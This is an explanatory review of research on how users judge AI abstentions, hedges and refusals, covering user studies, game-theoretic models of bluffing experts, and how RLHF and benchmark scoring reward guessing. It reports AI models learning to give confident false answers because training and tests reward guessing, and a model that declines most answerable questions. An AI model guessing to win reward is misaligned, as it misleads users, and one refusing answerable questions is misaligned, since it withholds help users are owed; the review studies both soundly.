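# How Users Interpret AI Abstentions: Competence, Trust and the Pressure to Guess

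## What counts as an abstention, and what is it compared with?

An abstention is a reply in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system withholds a definite answer, wholly or in part. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Such a model can produce a fluent answer even when it has no basis for one. In that case, it can hedge, admit ignorance or guess. Research on abstention covers how people react to these replies and how training and testing reward them.

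### Five replies to one question

Take the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put the question to the model DeepSeek-V3 three times and asked for a date only if the model knew it. The model produced three different dates, all wrong. (The true one falls in autumn.) A chatbot could reply to this question in five ways:

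- a correct answer, giving the right day in autumn
- a false answer, such as "1 January"
- a hedged answer, such as "I'm not sure, but I think it is in autumn"
- a no-answer reply, such as "I don't know his birthday"
- a policy refusal, such as "I can't share personal details about private individuals"

Hedged answers, no-answer replies and policy refusals are all abstentions, but they differ in what they give the user. A hedged answer still contains something to act on. A no-answer reply conveys only that the system lacks the knowledge or evidence to answer. A policy refusal does not show whether the system could answer, because it may have the information but withhold it on safety, legal or ethical grounds.

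Researchers define abstention differently. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024), a survey of the field, treats it as a scale from 0 (the system gives its answer unchanged) to 1 (it withholds the answer entirely), with partial abstention in between. The survey lists three grounds for abstaining: a defect in the question, a gap in the model's knowledge, and a conflict with human values. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025), a test of whether models recognise unanswerable questions, counts caveats and partial answers as abstentions but treats policy refusals as a separate subject.

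Papers use the word "refusal" in different senses. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reserves it for replies that decline on safety and ethical grounds, while *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses it for replies that decline for lack of knowledge. Anyone collecting findings on "user reactions to refusals" will therefore find two different literatures.

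There are good reasons not to pool no-answer replies with policy refusals. A no-answer reply about a birthday is evidence of what the system knows, so it bears directly on competence, while a policy refusal is mainly evidence of the rules its developer chose. The two also differ in who is held responsible. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, draw on theories of human refusal in which speakers who say they are unable to help take the blame themselves, those who cite outside rules place it on an authority, and those who object on moral grounds place it on the person who asked.

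Abstentions due to lack of knowledge and those due to safety concerns also differ inside the models. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four closely matched questions. One template asks how to find somebody's phone number. The model can't know the number if the person is fictional, and shouldn't reveal it if the person is real and the number is private. The other two questions are harmless variants that call for ordinary answers. Across six models, lack of knowledge and safety concerns shifted internal activity in broadly similar directions. But a classifier trained to detect the safety cases also detected the knowledge cases with 80 to 86% accuracy, while one trained on the knowledge cases reached only 58 to 63% on the safety cases, where chance is 50%. So a change that improves one kind of abstention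 may do little for the other, or may disrupt it.

Users see only the wording of an abstention, not how the system produced it, and the wording can be ambiguous. In an experiment by Nahar and colleagues, some participants read only that the system was "unable to answer that question". Others also read a reason, either too little relevant information or conflicting information. Only the versions with a reason make clear that the problem is the evidence and not a policy against answering.

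### What the studies measure

A claim that users "dislike" abstention can refer to at least five outcomes. Perceived competence is a user's judgement of how capable the system is. Trust is the user's stated belief that they can depend on the system. Reliance is behaviour, such as adopting an answer without checking it. Satisfaction is how pleased the user is with a reply or with the whole system. Perceived accuracy is how likely the user thinks a given answer is to be right.

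People confuse trust and reliance more often than any other pair. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and argues that a trust rating cannot stand in for a measure of reliance. Somebody may trust a system because it agrees with them, or depend on one they distrust because they have no alternative. The review also separates over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. A drop in reliance after a hedged answer therefore helps users if the answer was wrong but hurts them if it was correct, and researchers who record only the drop cannot tell which happened.

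*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight graduate students who trusted their teaching assistants more than AI but turned to AI more often, largely because it was always available and would not judge them. One student, who thought AI was terrible at mathematics, said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". These eight self-reports show that people can turn more often to a source they trust less, but not how common this is.

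Satisfaction can also differ from perceived accuracy, and this difference matters more for abstention. Nahar and colleagues had 599 people in the United States each read 18 questions with AI replies and rate their satisfaction with every reply on a five-point scale. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then false answers, then no-answer replies. Yet they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, so they preferred false answers to no answer despite having at least some sense that something was wrong. When they rated the system as a whole at the end, systems that abstained scored about the same on average as one that never did.

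That last rating averaged 13 items on warmth, competence, trust, usefulness and intention to use the system again. Answers to all 13 were so closely correlated that the score effectively measures a single general impression. It cannot show whether abstention raised trust while lowering perceived competence, or the reverse.

### What the abstention replaces

How users judge an abstention also depends on what they would have received instead. An abstention will nearly always look worse than a correct answer, since the user gets less. It should look better than a false answer to users who can spot the falsehood, but users who cannot will see only that one reply has content and the other does not. In ordinary use, the alternative is a mix of true and false answers, so the judgment depends on the proportion of each.

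Nahar and colleagues chose the proportions of true answers, false answers and abstentions in their experiment. The system that never abstained gave nine correct and nine false answers. The other systems abstained either two or four times in 18, and their remaining answers were also half true and half false, so abstaining did not make the other answers any more reliable. A system that withheld its weakest answers would get a larger share of the rest right, but the experiment's design excluded that benefit. Participants did not rate the definite answers of an abstaining system as more accurate, which was the correct judgment in this experiment.

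Some questions have no correct answer to compare an abstention with. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner who asks how much of a drug to give when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. Any definite dose would be a guess, so the useful reply is to ask for the weight. A model can also abstain too often. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model had the lowest rate of false statements when it answered, but declined 56.77% of the answerable questions. The wording of an abstention alone does not show whether it was appropriate.

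### How models learn to guess

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model produces. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) trace the problem partly to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays do not. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they predict that the model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays after pretraining, even if the text contains no errors. Hallucination is still avoidable in the finished product because a model can abstain when it is uncertain, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out.

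To abstain at the right moments, a system needs some estimate of its chance of being right. Calibration is the match between expressed confidence and the actual rate of being right. Of all the answers a well-calibrated system gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are correct. A system can be perfectly calibrated and still inaccurate, for example if it is right one time in ten and puts its confidence at 10%. Calibration alone also doesn't make a system abstain, because a system that correctly estimates its odds as poor may still guess if there is no penalty for a wrong answer.

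The drawbacks arise during later training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model toward replies that people are predicted to prefer. Usually, people pick the better of two replies, and developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which scores a reply by predicting how much people would like it. The language model generates replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Some newer methods skip the reward model and learn directly from the comparisons. Kirichenko and colleagues describe the purpose of this stage as improving user satisfaction, so it matters that satisfaction and perceived accuracy can diverge.

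Nahar and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how human ratings could reward guessing. A rater compares two replies to a question about the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850. One is "State College", which is false, and the other is that the system is not confident enough to answer. The rater may suspect that "State College" is wrong and still choose it because it is concrete. If enough raters do this, the reward model will learn to score the guess above the honest reply. Whether real raters and reward models behave this way is an empirical question.

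### When answering pays

The incentive can be put exactly. Suppose a correct answer earns $c$, a wrong answer earns $w$ and an abstention earns $a$, with $c$ greater than $w$. If the system has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$pc + (1-p)w.$$

Answering pays when this exceeds $a$. Subtracting $w$ from both sides gives $p(c-w) > a-w$, and so

$$p > \frac{a-w}{c-w}.$$

The right-hand side is the answer threshold, the probability of being right above which answering earns more than abstaining.

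In an ordinary exam, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or a blank earns 0. The threshold is therefore (0 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than a blank. A system with no information about Kalai's birthday that picks one of 365 days at random scores 1/365 of a point on average, compared with 0 for abstaining.

Penalizing wrong answers raises the threshold. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the threshold rises to 1/2, and if it loses 3 points, to 3/4. Kalai and colleagues note that partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. With no penalty but 0.75 points for "I don't know", the threshold is again 3/4. Only the relative distances between the three scores matter. OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That order puts the threshold between 0 and 1, but the right value depends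 on the harm an error would do. If a wrong answer instead earns more than an abstention, the threshold drops below zero, and even an answer that is certain to be wrong scores more than abstaining. User ratings can produce that order, and common benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) often produce the exam's threshold of zero.

The formula assumes that abstention has one fixed value. This fits a reply that gives no answer better than a hedged answer, which can be right or wrong and have a different value in each case. The formula also assumes that $p$ is the true probability. An overconfident system overestimates it, so it will answer too often when the threshold is positive.

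A model does not automatically learn the behaviour that its rewards favour, because the training algorithm can cancel out differences in those rewards. An earlier attempt to train one model to follow whatever confidence threshold the user stated had failed. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure to the training algorithm, which compared replies in groups and divided their rewards by the spread within each group. In a group with half the answers right and half wrong, a wrong answer counted as −1 whether the penalty was 1 point or 9, so the size of the penalty made no difference. They removed that division, rescaled the rewards to keep training stable, and trained a small model. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which the model abstained rose from about 19% to 49%,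 and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

Two empirical questions remain. What do users infer about a system's competence and trustworthiness when it hedges or gives no answer? What do systems learn from the ratings, votes, departures and test scores that set the values of $c$, $w$ and $a$?

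## When should admitting ignorance count as a sign of competence?

Whether "I don't know" is a sign of competence depends on who tends to say it. It is a bad sign if incompetent advisers say it more often than competent ones, but it can be a good sign if incompetent advisers usually bluff. Probability theory makes this precise, which provides a standard for judging how people actually react. Most of the older evidence on those reactions comes from experiments with human advisers and witnesses.

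### What an ideal observer would conclude

Suppose a good adviser knows the answers to 80% of questions and a poor adviser knows 40%. Advisers who know an answer are right and are aware that they know. The observer starts out thinking that the two types are equally likely. Let $g$ be the probability that a good adviser says "I don't know" and $b$ the probability that a poor one does. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that somebody who says it is a good adviser is

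$$\frac{g}{g+b}.$$

If both types are honest, $g$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.6, so "I don't know" cuts the chance that the adviser is good from 50% to 25%. An answer raises it to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. An honest admission of ignorance therefore hurts even a good adviser's reputation, and a second admission, on an unrelated question, lowers the chance to 10%.

Now suppose the good adviser is honest but the poor one always bluffs. Then $b$ is zero, and "I don't know" raises the chance that the adviser is good to 100%. An unchecked answer lowers it to 0.8/1.8, or 44%, because the poor adviser always gives an answer and the good one does so only 80% of the time.

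Most poor advisers presumably fall between these extremes. If a poor adviser bluffs on half of the questions he can't answer, $b$ is 0.3 and the chance after "I don't know" is 40%. If he bluffs on 90% of them, $b$ is 0.06 and the chance is 77%. The break-even point is two thirds, where both types say "I don't know" equally often. So an observer needs some idea of how common bluffing is before drawing any conclusion, and bluffing is hard to detect from outside.

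What an observer can learn from "I don't know" also depends on the question. If the observer knows that nobody could answer it, two honest advisers will both say "I don't know", and the chance stays at 50%. A dog owner who asks for a dose without giving the dog's weight is in this position. A definite answer would reveal much more, since only a bluffer would give one.

Checking the answers adds information. If each question has two possible answers, a bluffer is right half the time. On that assumption, the table shows the chance that the adviser is good after each kind of reply.

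| How the advisers behave | "I don't know" | Unchecked answer | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 25% | 67% | 67% | never happens |
| The good one is honest, the poor one always bluffs | 100% | 44% | 53% | 0% |
| Both always bluff when they don't know | never happens | 50% | 56% | 25% |

When only poor advisers bluff, a wrong answer proves that the adviser is poor, and "I don't know" is better for a reputation than a right answer. Real advisers also make honest mistakes, so in practice a wrong answer would be weaker evidence. The situation is also unstable, because a poor adviser who understood it would start saying "I don't know" too, and the words would lose their value as a sign of competence.

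When both types bluff, a wrong answer leaves the chance at 25%. An honest "I don't know" gives the same 25% when both types are honest, because in each case the observer has learned only that the adviser didn't know. If being wrong looks no worse than admitting ignorance, and a lucky guess looks better, then an adviser who cares about looking competent should guess.

### Why experts bluff, and what would stop them

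Backus and Little (2020), in *I Don't Know*, turn this problem into a game between a decision maker and an expert. Their running example is the head of an environmental agency who must decide how strictly to regulate a chemical. The game has five steps:

1. Chance settles three things independently. The chemical is harmful with probability $p_1$, which is at least 1/2. The expert is good with probability $p_g$. The question is easy with probability $p_e$, meaning that the scientific literature contains the answer.
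2. The expert learns whether the chemical is harmful only if he is good and the question is easy. A bad expert learns nothing, including whether the question is easy. A good expert who finds no answer can infer that the question is hard.
3. The expert reports that the chemical is harmful, that it is harmless, or that he doesn't know.
4. The decision maker picks a level of regulation between 0 and 1. The ideal level is 1 for a harmful chemical and 0 for a harmless one, and her loss is the square of her distance from the ideal.
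5. She may then learn more, and she forms a belief about whether the expert is good.

The expert wants that final belief to be as high as possible. He may also care about the quality of the policy, but Backus and Little focus on experts who care far more about their reputation.

Honesty helps the decision maker. If harm is as likely as not and the expert admits that he doesn't know, she can choose moderate regulation, which scores 0.75 on a scale where the ideal policy scores 1. If she acts fully on a bluffer's guess, she scores 0.5 on average. Bluffing also makes good advice less useful, because a decision maker who knows that some experts bluff will discount every definite report, including those from experts who know the answer.

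An equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which neither player can gain by behaving differently and the beliefs fit the strategies. In an honest equilibrium, informed experts report what they know and uninformed experts say "I don't know". Whether an honest equilibrium exists depends on what the decision maker finds out afterwards.

If she finds out nothing, there is no honest equilibrium. An expert who claims to know looks competent and runs no risk.

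One might expect checking the answer to solve this, but in the model it doesn't. Suppose that $p_1$, $p_g$ and $p_e$ are all 1/2. A quarter of experts are good but face a hard question, and half are bad, so one in three uninformed experts is good. An expert who says "I don't know" therefore ends up with a reputation of 1/3. If he guesses instead, he has an even chance of being right, in which case she concludes that he is certainly good. If he is wrong, she concludes only that he was uninformed, which puts him back at 1/3. Guessing is worth 2/3 on average. In general, if $u$ is the share of uninformed experts who are good, guessing that the chemical is harmful earns at least

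$$p_1 + (1-p_1)u,$$

which is always more than the $u$ he gets for honesty.

A good expert can't avoid this problem on a hard question, because he guesses no better than a bad one. But he does know that the question is hard. Backus and Little propose that the decision maker later check whether the question was answerable. A good expert can then safely say "I don't know" to a hard question, because she will see that nobody could have answered it, and his reputation will return to its starting value, $p_g$. If he guessed, she would know he had guessed even if he happened to be right.

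Bad experts are harder to discipline, because they can't tell which questions are hard. A bad expert who says "I don't know" gets $p_g$ if the question turns out to be hard and 0 if it turns out to be easy, so honesty earns him $(1-p_e)p_g$ on average. A guess earns him 1 if the question is easy and 0 if it is hard, or $p_e$ on average. He is therefore honest only if

$$p_e \le \frac{p_g}{1+p_g}.$$

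When half of experts are good, no more than a third of questions can be answerable. Even if nearly all experts are good, the limit only approaches one half. Complete honesty is thus confined to fields where most questions have no known answer, such as the frontier of research. (The expert must also care at least slightly about the policy, or the decision maker must check the answer too. Otherwise an informed expert has no reason to report the right one of the two answers.)

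Above that limit, there is still an equilibrium in which good experts are honest, unless one state of the chemical is much likelier than the other. Bad experts mix guessing with admissions, and say "I don't know" with probability

$$\frac{1-p_e(1+p_g)}{1-p_g}$$

until this falls to zero. With half of experts good and half of questions answerable, bad experts admit ignorance half the time. An expert who says "I don't know" to a question that proves unanswerable then sees his reputation rise from 1/2 to 2/3. If more than two thirds of questions are answerable, bad experts always guess, and "I don't know" comes only from good ones.

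Bad experts admit ignorance more often than good ones when most questions are hard, but less often when most are easy. Making questions easier can also lead to worse decisions, because bad experts respond by guessing more.

The pessimistic result about checking answers depends on a technical restriction that Backus and Little place on beliefs. They require experts with identical incentives to behave identically, and they don't let the decision maker read anything else into a surprising reply. Good and bad experts who lack the answer have identical incentives, so she can't conclude from a wrong guess that the expert is bad. The more common solution concept, perfect Bayesian equilibrium, allows her to draw that conclusion. Suppose 80% of experts are good and half of questions are answerable. An honest "I don't know" then leaves her believing there is a 67% chance that the expert is good. If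 she treats any error as proof of incompetence, guessing between two equally likely answers lowers that chance to 50% on average, so an expert who doesn't know the answer does better by admitting it.

Backus and Little argue that this threat isn't credible, because a good expert without an answer is in the same position as a bad one. That is reasonable for ideal observers, but experiments can test whether ordinary people judge a confident error more harshly than an error made with doubt.

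### The confidence heuristic

The experiments with human advisers mostly vary how confident the adviser sounds while giving an answer. They are therefore closer to tests of hedged answers than of abstentions, and provide only indirect evidence of how people would interpret a plain "I don't know".

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely each of several stocks was to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three. An earlier account of this research, Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), describes two advisers who assessed 24 stocks and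 were right equally often. Two thirds of the students in that account would rather have hired the overconfident one.

Price and Stone also looked at why students preferred the overconfident adviser. Students thought this adviser knew more, and in the third experiment they also thought the adviser had been right more often. Both impressions were related to which adviser they preferred. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic, meaning that people assume a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

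The assumption is sensible when advisers are honest, as in the first row of the table above. The students were wrong to apply it to advisers whose records were equally good. But the study's design may explain part of their preference. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out in *Cheap talk and credibility* that when the outcome is simply yes or no, confidence and closeness to the truth are hard to separate. If a stock rises, an adviser who gave it a 90% chance was closer than one who gave it 60%. Extreme forecasts also distinguish more clearly between stocks to buy and stocks to avoid, so a client may find them more useful.

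### What happens when a confident person is wrong

Experiments on witnesses give nearly the opposite result. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), by Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, reports two experiments in which an error did more damage to witnesses' credibility when they had been confident about it. A digest by the British Psychological Society describes the second experiment, in which participants judged two witnesses, one confident and one uncertain, who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first, participants found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the uncertain one more credible.

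Tenney and colleagues explain this by proposing that people infer how well calibrated somebody is. A confident witness's error suggests that the witness's confidence means little, even about the accident itself, whereas an uncertain witness's error is consistent with the doubt the witness expressed.

Two follow-up experiments support this explanation. Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) had participants choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. Participants believed the witness who had shown good calibration, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained their choices. Judging informants by their calibration takes some sophistication. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports four experiments in which adults discredited badly calibrated informants, while children aged five and six used confidence and accuracy separately but did not discredit those informants.

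The witness experiments made the errors obvious, whereas a student judging two financial advisers had to keep track of many forecasts. Sah and colleagues suspected that this difference explained the conflicting results, and designed two experiments to test this. Participants estimated the weights of people in photographs that showed only the head and shoulders. They assigned probabilities to 14 ten-pound ranges, received an estimate from a fictional adviser, and could then revise their own. The researchers told them that the adviser had seen full-body photographs. More accurate estimates earned participants more lottery tickets for a $100 prize.

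Each participant had one adviser, who was either about 95% or about 30% confident on average, and who was either right or wrong on all of the first five photographs. In the first experiment, with 184 people, participants learned the correct weight after each of these photographs. In the second, with 377 people, some received feedback on the adviser for free, some received none, and some could buy it with a lottery ticket. Participants then rated the adviser on six qualities, including competence, trust and reliability. The table shows the average of those ratings where feedback was free, with higher numbers being better.

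| Adviser | First experiment | Second experiment, free feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 95% confident | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Right, 30% confident | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Wrong, 30% confident | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Wrong, 95% confident | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Accuracy affected ratings most, but among advisers who were wrong, the confident ones were rated significantly lower. An ideal observer would also rate them lower, because if an adviser's stated confidence is honest and well calibrated, the chance of five misses in a row is about 17% at 30% confidence but only about three in ten million at 95%. Participants penalized too little confidence less. Accurate advisers who expressed doubt received slightly lower ratings in the first experiment, and the difference was not significant in the second.

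These results bear on the disputed assumption in Backus and Little's model. People judge a confident error more harshly than a doubtful one, so checking answers might discourage bluffing more than the model predicts. But no adviser in these experiments declined to answer, so the ratings don't show how "I don't know" would rank against either kind of error.

The penalty also appeared only in the ratings. Sah and colleagues measured influence separately, by how far participants moved from their own first estimate toward the adviser's. In the first experiment, they moved 84% of the way toward accurate advisers and 54% toward inaccurate ones, and the adviser's confidence made no significant difference. Here too, trust and reliance differed, because overconfident advisers got lower ratings but did not lose significantly more influence than other inaccurate advisers.

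Without feedback, participants couldn't tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, and they rated confident advisers higher than doubtful ones (3.54 against 3.20). They also moved 93% of the way toward confident advice and 60% of the way toward doubtful advice. Their ratings were still somewhat cautious, since a confident adviser they knew to be accurate scored 4.41, but they followed confident advisers of unknown accuracy about as closely as those who had proved right.

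The experiment with paid feedback is perhaps the closest to ordinary life, where checking an answer takes effort. Participants bought feedback about 22% of the times they could. Of those with a doubtful adviser, 53% bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. Because people check confident advice less often, they are to some extent less likely to discover overconfidence. Those who never paid moved 83% of the way toward confident advice and 42% toward doubtful advice, while among those who did pay, the adviser's confidence made no difference to how far they moved. Participants chose whether to pay, so some of this gap may reflect differences between people who check and people who don't. In this experiment, confidence also affected participants' ratings of the adviser less than their behavior, and the ratings of confident and doubtful advisers did not differ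 significantly.

The confidence heuristic and the witness experiments are therefore compatible. Confidence impresses people until they see that it was misplaced, and whether they see this depends on how easily they can check. The same question arises for AI answers, which users often can't verify when they receive them.

### Uncertain advisers and uncertain advice

An adviser can express uncertainty by describing their own state of mind ("I'm not sure, but I think the home team will win") or by describing the event ("The home team has a 60% chance of winning"). The older research on confidence doesn't clearly separate the two.

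*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice before predicting an uncertain event. In nine studies they rated the advice, and in two they chose between two advisers. As in earlier research, participants rated advisers who said they were "not sure" worse than confident ones. But they did not dislike advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who called one outcome "more likely" than another. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, they rated such advice the same as certain advice or higher, and most preferred the adviser who included uncertainty when choosing between two. Participants did, however, dislike it when an adviser who otherwise seemed confident added "probably".

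In later work, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested whether people would act on uncertain advice. They ran 12 incentivised studies with 17,615 participants, who chose between an adviser's forecast and their own. Some advisers added a confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. In all but one of the studies that tested this, participants chose the adviser's forecast more often when it came with an interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant. The studies are good evidence that precise statements of uncertainty do not make people ignore advice, because they had far larger samples than the older experiments and measured choices as well as ratings.

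Backus and Little's model suggests one reason. A good expert knows which questions are hard, and a range or a probability shows some of that knowledge. An adviser who says sales will probably be between 400 and 600 units has evidently thought about what could change them. "I'm not sure" doesn't show whether the question is hard or the adviser lacks knowledge. In a poster, Lohre (2020) draws a similar distinction between uncertainty caused by a speaker's lack of knowledge and uncertainty caused by randomness in the world, and proposes that people may find the second more acceptable.

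If this explanation is right, the findings may not carry over to every question that people ask a chatbot. Gaertig and Simmons's participants were predicting events that had not yet happened, so they could see that nobody could be certain. Some people do know Kalai's birthday, so a listener has less reason to attribute a system's uncertainty to the question. If the system gave a probability for each of several dates, those probabilities would describe only its own ignorance.

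Both advisers in Price and Stone gave numerical probabilities, so if people don't mind these, it is still unclear why the students preferred the more extreme ones. The format may explain some of this preference. The students repeatedly saw two advisers assess the same stocks, which made one look consistently timid. Gaertig and Simmons compared uncertain advice with certain advice, and claiming certainty about the future may look foolish in a way that a bold probability doesn't.

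Whether people read confidence as competence also depends on the listener. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems whose tempting first answers are wrong. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the context suggested that certainty was justified. The reversal appeared whether participants judged a single forecaster or chose between forecasters, in areas including finance, product performance and sport.

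Thoughtful people are not always more skeptical of confidence, however. In Price and Stone's third experiment, people with a greater need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking, were more inclined to prefer the overconfident adviser. Enjoying thought is a different trait from questioning one's first answer, and the two may have opposite effects on which adviser people prefer.

Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers seem more expert when their confidence varies from one prediction to the next. Advisers could lower their average confidence and still seem more expert than before, as long as they varied it more. This inference makes sense for an ideal observer, because someone who is equally sure of everything probably can't tell easy questions from hard ones. An AI system that answers some questions and abstains on others varies its confidence in an extreme way, but Nahar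 and colleagues' participants gave its answers no extra credit for this.

### Advisers in competition

Most of these experiments use fixed advisers, but real advisers can respond to how people treat them, and they often compete. Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* describes an experiment by Don Moore, one of Sah's co-authors, in which volunteers bought advice from competing advisers over several rounds. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and advisers responded by giving increasingly precise answers as the game went on. Buyers did learn to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

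Feedback thus restrained overconfidence less here than in Sah and colleagues' experiments, where each participant had a single adviser and could not switch to a bolder one. Competition seems to have driven the advisers, since the escalation in precision disappeared when buyers could only take or leave one person's advice.

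## How do hedged answers change trust and reliance?

The experiments with human advisers suggest that advisers who express doubt lose some credibility when nobody checks the answer, but keep more of it when the answer proves wrong. Since 2024, researchers have run similar tests on AI systems. In most of these tests, they record both how people rate a hedged answer and what people do with it, so they can examine whether hedging helps the user.

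### Hedges in medical answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people could not answer. Some participants worked without AI. The rest saw AI answers from a fictional search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and chosen them so that four were right and four wrong. The AI answers came with links, and everyone could search the web.

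Kim and colleagues showed one group only plain answers. Two other groups saw hedges on a random half of the answers, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right. The hedge replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" and was either first-person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", or impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of the answer stayed the same.

| | Plain answers only | Half with first-person hedges | Half with impersonal hedges | No AI |
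|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matches the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

All three differences between first-person hedges and plain answers were statistically significant. Those for impersonal hedges went in the same direction but were not.

People without AI gave the same answer as the system 58.4% of the time, so that much agreement can occur without reliance. Plain answers raised agreement by 22.5 points, and the mixture that included first-person hedges raised it by 16.4. The hedges reduced the system's influence by about a quarter. Because half of the system's answers were wrong, people who were less influenced by it answered more questions correctly. People without AI still did slightly better than any other group. They based 93% of their answers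 on their own web search, compared with 19% in the group that saw only plain answers.

Some of the participants' reports about checking are doubtful. Participants in the plain group said they relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 75% of questions, but they clicked a link on fewer than 3%. One participant explained that it was enough for a link's title to agree with the answer.

In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues found that hedges made people more accurate when the system was wrong and less accurate when it was right. When the system was wrong, people answered correctly 43.6% of the time after a plain reply and 52.0% after a first-person hedge. When it was right, the hedge lowered their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. Impersonal hedges had larger effects, raising accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the system was wrong and lowering it from 94.8% to 83.1% when it was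 right.

These figures give a rough rule for when to hedge. Suppose a hedge raises users' accuracy by $G$ points on wrong answers and lowers it by $L$ points on right ones. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the hedge helps on average when $(1-p)G > pL$, or

$$p < \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

This is 8.4/(8.4 + 3.0), or about 74%, for first-person hedges and 15.2/(15.2 + 11.7), or about 57%, for impersonal hedges. The estimates are noisy, and the rule treats all errors as equally serious, which is doubtful in medicine. But if the figures held for a system that is right 90% of the time, hedging every answer with either wording would make its users less accurate.

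### First-person and impersonal hedges

Impersonal hedges seem to be the stronger warning when hedged answers are compared with plain ones within each group. In the impersonal group, people agreed with 84.7% of plain answers and 70.9% of hedged ones. In the first-person group, agreement fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not significant. Comparing the groups with each other instead makes first-person hedges look stronger.

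The plain answers, those without a hedge, seem to explain this. When a plain answer was wrong, people in the first-person group got the question right 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal group and 33.0% among people who never saw a hedge. First-person doubt may have made people more careful with all of the system's answers, while impersonal doubt mostly affected the answers that contained it. Kim and colleagues did not test this directly, and some of the difference could be due to chance because the groups were small.

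Participants' own explanations fit this pattern. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group cited the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%). Similarly, the research on human advisers found that people dislike "I'm not sure" but accept statements about how uncertain the event is.

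A few participants suspected that the system hedged for other reasons: to look thoughtful, to avoid liability, or to obey a rule against giving medical advice without a caveat. Someone who takes a hedge for a legal formality has little reason to check the answer.

### What the wording conveys on its own

Kim and colleagues' participants judged full answers with reasons and links. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested what people infer from the wording alone. Each of their 25 participants saw 106 trivia questions about the capitals of little-known countries. Each question came with only the beginning of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin, such as "I'm certain it's...". Participants chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later.

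People relied on confident openings 89% of the time and on doubtful ones 10% of the time. They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is..." 86% of the time, almost as often as on explicitly confident ones. When an opening had no hedge, people evidently assumed the system was sure.

Participants split over the phrases between the extremes. They relied on "I think it's" 44% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% and "I believe it's" 64%, compared with 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". With only 25 participants, one person's choice changes a phrase's rate by four percentage points, so the exact order means little ("it is likely" scored higher than "it's very likely"). But when a system says "I think", about half of its users will rely on the answer and the other half will check it.

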